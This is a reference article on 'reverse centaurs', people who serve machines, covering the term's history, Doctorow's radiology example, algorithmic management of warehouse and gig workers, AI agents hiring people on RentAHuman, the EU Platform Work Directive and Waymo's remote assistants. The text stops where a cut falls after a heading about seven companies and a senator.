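# Reverse centaurs: human labour in the service of AI systems that are not yet reliable

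## What centaurs and reverse centaurs are

In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person who directs a machine and gets help from it, such as someone who writes with a spelling checker. A reverse centaur is a person who serves a machine. The machine sets the task or the pace, or it produces work that the person must correct and answer for, and the person supplies whatever the machine lacks, such as hands, eyesight or common sense. One example is a warehouse worker who stands at a station while robots bring up shelves, and who has to pick an item from each before the next arrives. Both names come from the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on the body of a horse. The head represents whichever side is in control, which is the person in a centaur and the machine in a reverse centaur.

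Jobs like the warehouse worker's exist because machines do some parts of a task well and other parts badly. AI has created similar jobs in offices, and much of the newer work of this kind involves AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. When given a software bug, a chatbot offers advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and reports back.

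How much help an agent needs depends on its reliability, the share of attempts it gets right, rather than on the hardest task it has ever completed. Small failure rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only about 36 per cent of the time, assuming errors are independent and the agent does not fix them. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 82 per cent. Agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fail often enough that somebody has to check and correct their work.

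Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for a person whose input or approval an automated process requires. The term applies whether or not that person has the time, knowledge or authority to change anything.

### Where the words come from

Writers have applied "centaur" to mixtures of man and machine for almost a century. O'Toole (2026) collected dated examples in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The earliest is from 1929, when the novelist Booth Tarkington described a racing car and a stunt plane as the "centaur fantasy, half-man, half-machine" come true. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Wilhelm Keilhau gave the name to a soldier laughing in the turret of a tank. These centaurs enjoy commanding their machines, but O'Toole also found gloomier examples. In a lecture series printed in 1955, Robert C. Pollock used the word for a worker who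 lives by the clock in a "pre-arranged world without a future". In 1969 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter imagined computers wired to the brain and foresaw "a cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur". The Minotaur has an animal's head on a human body, so Walter came very close to the idea of the reverse centaur half a century early.

The present sense of "centaur" comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer during the game, and by December 2001 members of an online chess forum were calling it centaur chess. One member had to explain the word to another, so it was evidently familiar to some players and new to others. The entry *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026) on the etymology site Wordorigins.org rejects the common claim that Kasparov coined the term, and its compiler knows of no case in which he used it for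 teams of humans and computers.

The idea's best-known success also came from chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating masters who had stronger hardware. Kasparov explained the win by saying that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Saghafian and Idan (2024) quote him at length in *Effective Generative AI*. Engines later surpassed their human partners, but his point about process still applies to other kinds of work, where the result depends on how person and machine divide the job as well as on how good each of them is.

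Researchers have since used "centaur" in other senses. Saghafian and Idan use it for a hybrid model that learns from human intuition, so a language model tuned on people's feedback is partly a centaur. A Stanford working paper, *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, calls for "centaur evaluations", tests in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Neither usage specifies whether the person or the AI is in charge, and the term "reverse centaur" depends on that distinction.

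The term "reverse centaur" is much newer. The Wordorigins entry cites a use from September 2021 and dates the first use by Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer and technology industry critic who popularised it, to April 2022, but Doctorow was using it by 17 February 2021. Doctorow (2021) defined it in *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* as a system in which "the machine uses the human for support, not the other way around".

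The September 2021 example is an aside in a *PLOS One* paper about economic planning, *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services* (Samothrakis, 2021). Samothrakis gives a reason to expect reverse centaurs. Firms have an incentive to automate the manager before the worker, because software that organises taxi drivers is easier to build than a car that drives itself, and the economy may therefore drift towards very low wages for people who help machines. Samothrakis and Doctorow both cite Sarah O'Connor's *Financial Times* column on warehouse robots, so the two uses are probably related. Casilli (2021) circulated that column, with its subtitle about humans "working at a robot pace", to a mailing list on 10 February, a week before Doctorow's post.

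Doctorow's use of the term has changed since then. The 2021 post has two main examples. One is the warehouse, where robots set the speed and people do the picking, because robots handle odd-shaped goods badly. The other is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where pieceworkers do small mental tasks that software cannot. In the spring of 2022, Doctorow (2022) emphasised who gives the orders, picturing a delivery driver as the body and the AI as the head in *Podcasting "Revenge Of the Chickenized Reverse Centaurs"*. By 2024 the reverse centaur could be someone who checks an AI's work, as the title of Doctorow's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* shows. A year later it could be a freelance writer who takes the blame for what a chatbot made up.

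*The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, the book that collects these ideas, came out on 23 June 2026. It defines a reverse centaur as a human "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a site at the University of Texas. The description from the book's British publisher, Verso Books, adds that the human works "at an inhuman, machine pace".

### Four questions to ask of a job

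A driver following an app, a pieceworker labelling pictures and a doctor countersigning a diagnosis have different problems, and a remedy for one may not help another. Four questions distinguish these cases. The questions are this reference's own, but each draws on something Doctorow stresses in one of his definitions.

- Who decides what to do? The person may pick the tasks and call on the machine, or the machine may hand out the tasks.
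- Who sets the pace? A machine can do this openly, with a timer or a quota, or simply by producing work faster than anyone can read it.
- Who gets the work the machine cannot do? These leftovers may be physical, like picking a bag of plaster off a shelf, or mental, like finding the one wrong line in a long program.
- Who answers for errors? The person may answer for a judgement they made, or for one that a machine made and they approved.

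Workers can be reverse centaurs to different degrees and in different ways. A pieceworker on Mechanical Turk does tasks left over from automation but can decline them. A driver may follow an app's instructions all day but never correct its output.

### Two ways to put AI in a radiology department

Doctorow's clearest illustration is a thought experiment about a hospital in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture from December 2025. In it, some AI systems spot tumours that some radiologists miss. A hospital whose radiologists each read about 100 X-rays a day could buy such a system as a second opinion. The radiologist and the AI both read each image, and if only the AI finds a tumour, the radiologist looks again. The extra looks take time, so each radiologist's daily total falls to 98. The hospital accepts that because it wants to find the tumours. Doctorow, a cancer patient,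 says he would be delighted.

In the other version, a salesman tells the hospital's chief executive that dismissing nine tenths of the radiologists would save $20 million a year. The hospital would pay the salesman's company $10 million of that and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would oversee the AI's diagnoses at great speed, staying alert although the AI is nearly always right. When it missed a tumour, the fault would be theirs, because their signatures would be on the diagnosis.

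If nine tenths of the department cost $20 million, the whole department cost about $22.2 million, and the tenth that stays costs about $2.2 million. With $10 million for the software, the hospital now pays $12.2 million for the same number of readings. The salesman does not mention that each remaining radiologist covers the work of ten, or 1,000 X-rays a day if the caseload does not change. Over an eight-hour day, the time for each image drops from almost five minutes to 29 seconds. The second-opinion plan increases spending instead. Reading the same number of X-rays at 98 a day per radiologist takes about 2 per cent more radiologist time, which adds some $450,000 a year to the original payroll, before the cost of the software.

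| | AI as second opinion | AI as first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to do? | The radiologist reads every image; the AI can only prompt another look | The AI makes the diagnosis; the radiologist approves it or objects |
| Who sets the pace? | The radiologist, and the hospital accepts the lower total | The AI, whose output a tenth of the staff must keep up with |
| Who gets the work the machine cannot do? | The radiologist, as part of a whole job | The radiologist, whose job is now mostly the search for rare, serious mistakes |
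| Who answers for errors? | The radiologist, for their own reading | The radiologist, for the AI's reading |

In the last row, the radiologist signs in both hospitals, as radiologists did before AI. It is reasonable for professionals to answer for their work, but signing becomes a problem when the radiologist no longer has the chance to form an independent judgement. Doctorow calls the second radiologist an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that keeps blame away from those who made the decision.

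Doctorow uses the story to argue that investors are betting on the salesman's hospital, since nobody puts hundreds of billions of dollars into making radiology more expensive. The story cannot establish that, because its figures are invented and leave out lawsuits over missed tumours and the possibility that a hospital would order more readings if they were cheaper. But it does isolate the choice a real hospital would face, because the software could be identical in both versions. A buyer could not tell from the software's accuracy alone whether the radiologists would be centaurs or reverse centaurs.

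### Handing over a whole task

Researchers who study office work have also sorted AI users into types, with names that overlap confusingly with Doctorow's. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. All had the same tools, and nobody told them how to work with the AI. From nearly 5,000 exchanges, the researchers identified three styles. Cyborgs, 60 per cent of the group, worked in continuous dialogue with the AI on every part of the task. Centaurs, 14 per cent, gave it selected parts and kept control of the rest. Self-automators, 27 per cent, handed over the whole workflow and accepted the output with few or no changes.

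The types differ in who selects what needs doing and who works out how to do it. Centaurs make both decisions themselves. Cyborgs choose the task but let the AI shape the method, and self-automators give up both decisions. In a fourth possible combination, the AI selects the tasks and people decide how to carry them out. None of the consultants, who were free to arrange their own work, worked this way. This combination is the closest match in the scheme to the job of a warehouse picker, where software assigns the next item to fetch.

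The centaurs got the right answer most often. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its work and accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. The result does not prove that working like a centaur makes anyone more accurate, because the consultants chose their own styles and the better analysts may have preferred to keep control. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and people may hand over more work to its successors with less harm. The experiment gives stronger evidence that "human in the loop" covers very different behaviour, even among people with the same job, software and instructions.

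Ethan Mollick, who writes on AI and work at the Wharton School, has a kinder name for someone who delegates to AI, the conjurer. Arnold (2026), in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, takes three types from Mollick's book *Coexistence* and applies them to a job in higher education. The conjurer hands a substantial task to the AI and evaluates the result, a step that self-automators mostly skipped. Arnold uses AI to turn each week's circulars into a short audio briefing. An agent also tracks student admissions and flags missing documents and students who need a letter, and Arnold deals with those cases. This looks like a reverse centaur's work on the third of the four questions, since the agent does the routine part and the person gets the exceptions. But Arnold wrote the queries, decides what to do about each case, and could stop using the agent next week.

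So delegating even an entire task does not put a person in a machine's service. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, makes the same point with two freelance writers, one of them himself. He wanted to quote a remark from a podcast but could not remember which podcast. He had Whisper, a transcription program that runs on a laptop, transcribe some 30 hours of audio while he did other work, then searched the transcripts and checked the quotation against the recording. Doctorow counts himself a centaur, although the machine did all the transcribing.

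The other writer's byline was on a summer reading guide, published by Hearst, that recommended books a chatbot had made up. The same person had written nearly all of a 64-page supplement, which Doctorow reckons was work for dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow says he does not know whether anyone ordered the writer to use AI, but he argues that the workload made an order unnecessary, because one person could neither fill those pages without AI nor check them. If he is right, an employer can turn someone into a reverse centaur through workload alone, without telling them to use AI.

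Carelessness is a separate matter, because a self-automator who sends a bad memo has freely made a poor choice. Doctorow compares the free user of AI to a cyclist who chooses the bicycle over the bus and may then ride recklessly and crash. A courier may also crash, but from trying to meet an impossible quota.

### Some hard cases

The term "reverse centaur" does not apply to an employee whose human boss dictates every task, times the work and blames everyone else when it goes wrong. This person may be worse off than many reverse centaurs, but no machine gives the orders or leaves gaps to fill. Doctorow describes part of this trouble as "chickenization", labour economists' word for the way American poultry processors tell farmers which chicks to buy, which vets to use and when to turn off the lights, while treating them as independent contractors with no guaranteed pay. Chickenization does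 not require a computer. Doctorow's "chickenized reverse centaur", such as a driver for a delivery app, suffers from both conditions at once.

The boundary is less clear than the terms suggest, because there is a boss behind every machine too. Doctorow insists on this, writing of the warehouses in the 2021 post that the problem "isn't automation, it's power". Pennisi (2026), in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, quotes the book's advice to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". But the machine does change the job. A foreman gets tired, looks away and will sometimes listen to an excuse, whereas software can issue the next task as soon as the last one ends. A workable test is whether a person chose this task for this worker. If a manager chose it and sent it through an app, the worker still serves the manager, but if the software chose it, within targets that a manager set once,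 the worker serves the software as well.

An airline pilot using autopilot is a mixed case. The pilot chooses the heading and altitude, turns the system on and can turn it off, and so looks like a centaur. But when the instruments fail or the aircraft leaves the conditions the autopilot can handle, the system disconnects and the pilot has to take control, possibly at the worst moment of the flight. The pilot in command is also responsible for the flight throughout. In these two respects, the pilot resembles the radiologist in the salesman's hospital. Unlike that radiologist, the pilot has standing authority to take over and is trained for the moment when it becomes necessary. "Centaur" is still the better description, though this centaur has to be ready to step in when the autopilot fails. Doctorow draws a similar line for cars. According to Ethics Unwrapped, he loves the feature that warns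 him when he drifts out of his lane, and he can switch it off.

A programmer who chose to spend all day reviewing code written by agents is hard to classify using Doctorow's lecture. Doctorow grants that plenty of coders love using AI, nearly all of them senior people who decide for themselves how to use it. His example is generating style sheets for a web page, where the coder can see at a glance whether the result works. But he also calls reviewing an AI's code the "most boring, soul-crushing part of the job", and describes it as the typical work of a reverse centaur in software. This programmer chose how to use AI, as the senior coders did, but spends the day doing the work Doctorow associates with reverse centaurs.

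By definition, a reverse centaur must correct the machine's output. A programmer who could go back to writing code by hand tomorrow, losing only speed, is therefore a centaur. But if the employer starts setting deadlines by what the agents can produce, the same programmer doing the same reviews can no longer stop, and becomes a reverse centaur. Nobody imposes this change on a particular day, and the programmer may not notice it until first trying to turn an agent down. Having chosen the work doesn't make the bugs easier to find in either situation.

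### Whether the term condemns what it should describe

Doctorow says in the lecture that it is obviously "nice to be a centaur" and "horrible to be a reverse centaur". He describes the reverse centaur as a "squishy meat appendage". An employer could fairly object that calling a worker a reverse centaur assumes the job is bad before anyone has looked at it.

The law professor Daniel Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, quotes a passage from the book in which Doctorow bets that people who call a tool worse than useless are reverse centaurs who had it imposed on them, and that those who like it are centaurs who chose it themselves. This is an interesting prediction if one can tell the two groups apart without asking how they feel about the tool, but if disliking it counts as evidence of being a reverse centaur, the prediction cannot be proved wrong.

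Asking the four questions first avoids this problem. Contracts, software settings and work logs will usually show who sets the quota, who may refuse a task, who gets the failed cases and who signs, whether or not anybody minds. We can then investigate whether the arrangement is bad, and sometimes it will not be. Drivers who follow a satnav turn by turn let a machine choose the route and seldom resent it. Some people may well prefer a steady supply of small, well-defined decisions to a job that occupies them after hours.

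A neutral substitute is also hard to find. "Human in the loop" has favourable connotations. Candelon and colleagues write that the usual advice to keep humans in the loop "sounds reassuring" but is dangerously incomplete.

Some readers who think Doctorow is wrong about AI still value the concept. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, argues that people who expect AI to blow over misjudge what it can do, but he calls the analogy "phenomenal". A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, disputes Doctorow's cynicism about the AI safety movement. They are right that the concept does not depend on his opinions. Doctorow told the lecture audience that AI is "just a word guessing program" and cannot do their jobs, which poorly describes agents that complete a day's programming. But a person can serve a machine whether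 it is right six times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. As reliability rises, there are fewer errors to correct, and each one is harder to find.

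## When software gives workers their orders

Warehouses and delivery firms used software to direct workers well before AI agents could write code. The software sets each task and its timing, and a person does it because a robot would be too clumsy or too expensive. Workers in these jobs seldom correct the software's output. The use of software to assign, time, monitor and rate people's work is called algorithmic management.

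*Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?* (Noponen, Feshchenko and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles on algorithmic management. The title refers to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and prescribed the best way to make each movement. Taylor's system needed a large staff of managers, but software can time thousands of people at once, and it need not be sophisticated. Under the broad definition the review favours, a timer that sends warnings counts as algorithmic management if a supervisor used to give them.

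### From assignment to penalty

By the time an Amazon delivery driver starts work, software has divided the day's parcels among the vans and put each van's stops in order. An app shows the driver where to go next. Cameras in the van film the road and the driver, and software picks out events such as a glance at a phone. These events and the delivery results go into the driver's score. Amazon also scores the subcontractor that employs the driver, which gives the subcontractor a reason to act when a driver has a bad week, even if nobody at Amazon ever speaks to the driver.

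Warehouses do much of their monitoring through workers' handheld scanners, which record who handled each item and when. France's data protection regulator described three of the resulting measurements in a decision on Amazon's French warehouses, published in January 2024. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, as a sign of careless work. Another flagged a scanner idle for ten minutes or more, and a third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. A worker could therefore be flagged for hurrying or for going to the toilet. Amazon disputed the regulator's conclusions, saying that such systems are standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

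Other companies do much the same. UPS delivery trucks have 200 sensors each, and drivers have a 74-page guidebook, according to research that Noponen and colleagues cite. Customers of ride-hailing platforms do part of the monitoring for free when they rate drivers, and some platforms automatically close a driver's account if the average rating falls too low.

Software can also penalise workers through the next assignment it gives them or withholds. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites the ruling along with Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Those drivers couldn't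 see the software's rules, but they worked out what it would probably do and took the rides without a manager having to order them to.

### Controlled like employees, paid like contractors

An employer who pays by the hour loses money when a worker stands idle, but a platform that pays by the delivery doesn't, so it has less reason to design software that avoids wasting workers' time. If the app sends a courier to a restaurant before the food is ready, the courier might wait 15 minutes without pay. Here too the worker makes up for the software's shortcomings, although few people would describe waiting as correcting an AI.

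This is why the contractor's status matters so much in chickenization. The poultry processors that inspired the word have divided up the United States, so each farmer has only one possible buyer, which sets its price after the birds are grown. Doctorow argues that Uber similarly keeps drivers' pay high enough to cover their car loans and fuel but too low for them to save up and leave. He gives no evidence that Uber calculates pay this way, but a platform that lowered its rates until drivers began to quit would reach about the same pay without that calculation. In his more concrete example, DoorDash couriers could not see the full amount on offer until they had taken the job, which made it difficult to turn down the bad ones.

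Amazon's delivery drivers only partly fit Doctorow's term "chickenized reverse centaurs", which he applies to them in *Oops! All linkdump!*, a May 2023 post on his blog, Pluralistic. They wear Amazon vests and drive vans built to Amazon's specifications, but they work for small firms called Delivery Service Partners. Doctorow had earlier defined a chickenized worker as someone wrongly classified as a contractor, and these drivers are generally employees. The owner of the small firm is closer to the chicken farmer, with a single customer that dictates how to run the business. The drivers' problem is that their employer controls little. When one group won a union contract with $30 an hour and the right to refuse unsafe work, Amazon could still end its agreement with the firm that had signed the contract.

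Some workers have pushed back by exploiting the software's rules. Amazon's app offered certain deliveries only to drivers near the warehouse, so drivers hung phones from the trees outside. DoorDash couriers organised to decline low offers, which forced the algorithm to raise them. These tricks work only if workers can figure out the software's rules, which the company can change overnight.

### Why a firm might automate the manager first

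Samothrakis argues that firms automate the manager before the worker because dispatching taxis is easier than driving them. For the argument to hold, the information a dispatcher needs must already be digital, as it is when every driver carries a phone with GPS. The software must be cheap to copy, whereas each additional robot costs money to build. Its mistakes must also be tolerable, as when a bad dispatch wastes ten minutes, often the driver's, while a bad turn by a driverless car can kill someone. There must also be enough people willing to take the software's orders at the going wage.

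Software that directs workers can save a firm more by speeding up the work than by replacing managers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warehouse pays pickers $20 an hour and has one supervisor on $30 an hour for every 15 pickers. Supervision adds $2 to the cost of each picker's hour, bringing it to $22. If software does the supervising for 50 cents per picker-hour, the total falls to $20.50. If tighter timing also gets 10 per cent more picks out of each hour, the work that used to cost $22 costs about $18.64. More than half of that saving comes from the faster pace, so a firm could want the software even if it kept some of its supervisors.

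The calculation also shows how automating the manager can delay automating the worker. A robot that did the same picking for $20 an hour would have been a good purchase when the picker cost $22, but it is a bad one at $18.64. The robot becomes worthwhile if the picker's wage rises above $21.50 or the robot's cost falls below $18.64. The example leaves out injuries and resignations, which the firm also has to pay for and which would make the robot worthwhile sooner.

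The argument fails where software cannot measure the work. An app can count a care worker's visits but cannot detect whether the patient was frightened, and a supervisor who trains people or settles quarrels does more than assign tasks. The argument also fails where the worker's task is itself digital. AI agents now write much of the code at software companies, while people decide what to build. There, AI took over the worker's task before the manager's, and programmers became something like managers.

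Workers can still be replaced after their managers have been automated. Noponen and colleagues point out that a ride-hailing company would not have to change its business model much to replace drivers with self-driving taxis. The software that directs drivers can direct vehicles instead, and the company has years of trip records to plan with.

### The evidence on autonomy, pay and injuries

Research on algorithmic management is mostly critical. Noponen and colleagues conclude that companies have so far used algorithmic management mainly to control workers, and they cite an earlier review that found mostly negative effects on motivation. But much of the literature consists of case studies of how workers feel, and until about 2021 nearly all of it concerned platforms, most often Uber. These studies can show what the work is like for the people interviewed, but they are a poor guide to how common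 those experiences are or whether the same people would be happier with a human boss.

Dependence on the income seems to matter as much as the software. Research cited in the review found that people who used platforms to supplement other earnings were more satisfied, and earned more, than those who lived on platform work. People with other earnings can log off when the offers are poor, which full-time workers can't afford to do.

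Some workers have better experiences. A study of the food delivery company Wolt found "lenient algorithmic management". The company did not dock couriers' pay or otherwise penalise them, and they could reach a human when something went wrong. They were comparatively content. Online freelancers in another study had considerable freedom and varied work, although some also had low pay and too little sleep. Since Wolt also used software to direct its couriers, it is hard to blame algorithmic management as such for the worse experiences.

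MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) mentions a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The managers tended to say that management software improved their decisions, though many also had worries, such as unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong. This is evidence that the software benefits the managers who use it, but the survey did not include the workers they manage.

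Pay is low, but it is difficult to attribute this to software. One study in the review covered five websites for small online tasks and found average earnings of $2.69 an hour, or $2.03 after counting unpaid time. Simet and Bacciarelli report a more recent survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who made less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage. Over half had gone a whole day without eating properly at some point in the previous year because they were short of money. Most French delivery platforms treat their couriers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not protect them. A platform that used the same app to direct employees would have to pay them at least three times as much.

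The evidence on suspensions points more directly to the software. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Roughly one worker in seven had therefore lost access to the job without doing anything wrong. Suspended workers may be more likely to answer such a survey, which would inflate the share. Even so, software is not ready to suspend workers on its own if nearly half of those it suspends are cleared on review. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

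Injuries are the most serious and most disputed charge against Amazon's warehouses. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that the warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff also described an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon called the report selective and out of date, and said that a second internal team had found the study's conclusions invalid. Comparing companies cannot show whether the pace causes the injuries, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, goods and staff turnover. A better test, which only Amazon is in a position to run, would slow the pace at some warehouses, leave it unchanged at similar ones and compare the injuries.

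### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers to supply people for errands that an AI agent cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or checking whether a shop is open. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the customer describes the task, the place and the proof required, and sets a budget. People apply, and either the customer or the customer's agent picks one. The worker sends back evidence, such as a photograph, and the customer approves it and releases the payment, which is held in escrow until then. Agents can do all this through a direct software connection instead of the web page.

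RentAHuman's launch attracted a great deal of publicity. Pereira (2026), in *RentAHuman.ai*, wrote that AI systems drive activity on the site by making the requests, rather than the people who sign up. Within two weeks RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, then downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, or nearly 1,800 registered workers for each listing. The median pay was $25 per worker.

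Very little of this work can be shown to have been finished. RentAHuman showed 37 listings as completed, but on 35 of them no worker's place had been filled. Customers can manually mark a job as completed, so the label does not prove that anybody did it. Some workers may also have done jobs that the records missed. One of the researchers tried a small task, which was to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

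It is also unclear how many of the customers were agents. About a third of the February listings came through software connections rather than the website, but people can use those too. One of these listings, from an account called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and said, "I need a body." It drew 31 applications. An agent may well have written it, or a person may have written it as a joke.

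By 31 May the site had more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and 531 had already been cancelled. Removing advertisements and other entries that were not tasks left 779. The sites labelled 676 of these as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots. The labels are unreliable, since in February RentAHuman had marked nearly every listing as human, including those that came through software. Still, the best available count suggests that people posted most of the tasks.

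The listings show what this kind of work could demand. Almost half required the worker to do something in the physical world, 37 per cent required a photograph as proof, and 31 per cent required proof of identity. An AI agent has no other way to verify that someone visited a shop, for example, so the worker has to document the visit as well as make it, for pay that may not cover the extra work.

YeckehZaare's data contain no record of who did the work or got paid. In early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed jobs. Two rival sites were nearly empty in May, and in August one had no open listings and the other had four. Agents can hire people, but there is no good evidence yet that they do so on any significant scale. Uber and Amazon direct far more people with much older kinds of software.

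### The EU's Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate this kind of management. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. The directive probably doesn't cover ordinary warehouse employees, even if a scanner times each item they pick.

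Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other automated decisions, talk to a contact person with the authority to deal with the matter, and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

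These rights belong to contractors as well as employees, but the rule most directly related to pace protects only those who count as employees. It bans using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. The directive also makes employee status easier to establish. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. In effect, detailed orders from an app become evidence of employment.

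Software may still hand out jobs and set pay, because the requirement for a human decision covers only the most serious cases. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, train them, give them the authority to override decisions and protect them from dismissal for doing so. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. A platform could have one person approve hundreds of suspensions a day, and regulators and courts would have to decide whether that satisfied the law.

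Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions warned that some governments planned to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

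The delay matters to workers because a directive is addressed to governments. A courier in Germany generally cannot enforce it against a private company until Germany passes a law to implement it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a country that is late.

Spain's experience suggests that passing such a law is easier than enforcing it. Spain adopted its Riders' Law for delivery workers before the directive existed. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* found that one company responded by changing its operations in ways that left riders about as subordinate as before. Labour inspectors and even the company's middle managers knew this, but a year after the law took effect nobody had penalised the company.

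## The people behind systems sold as autonomous

Customers can see the courier who follows an app's orders, but other people who keep automated services running work out of sight, often in another country, and customers may believe that nobody is involved. Some of these workers stand in for a machine that does not work, so customers who pay for automation get manual labour. Some help a machine that usually works but occasionally gets stuck. Others produce the examples a machine learns from and never handle a customer's request.

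These jobs differ in what would happen if everyone doing them stopped work. If the workers were standing in for the machine, the service would stop. If they were helping it, the service would continue until something unusual happened. If they were training it, customers would notice nothing that day, but the next version might be no better than the current one.

The historian David Mindell argues that automation moves people elsewhere instead of removing them. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) applies his argument to self-driving cars, and cites a count of 168 people needed to keep one "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. When Tennant and Stilgoe did their interviews, most test cars still carried a safety driver, like the one in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Engineers joked that you could recognise a driverless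 car by the two people in the front. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and its cars get help from people in offices.

### How a Waymo gets help

Remote assistance is advice that a person gives from a distance to a vehicle or robot that cannot determine how to proceed. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares it to the advice a dispatcher gives a human lorry driver. Aurora, where Interiano works, runs driverless lorries, and its assistants deal with situations such as unusual road closures.

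When a van blocks a Waymo's lane and could be either parked or about to move, the car's software may send a request for help to an available human assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the van. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and may delay or reject it, for example if a cyclist is approaching. The assistant then waits in a pool for a request from another car. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said that the exchange takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves most questions by itself before anyone answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean.

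Waymo said in its post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles were then giving over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines, where outside vendors help supervise them. A senior team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions and the police. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

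Waymo insists that its assistants give advice and do not drive, and message delays help to explain why. The median one-way delay between a car and an assistance centre is 150 milliseconds for centres in America and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Someone steering a car from Manila would see each hazard a quarter of a second late, and the command to brake would take another quarter of a second to arrive. That half second hardly matters to someone deciding whether a van is parked. The car's software handles steering, braking and collision avoidance throughout. Waymo rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while its assistants do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

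Remote assistants advise the car rather than steer it, but their advice sometimes determines what it does. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped, as the law required, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

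### What seven companies told a senator

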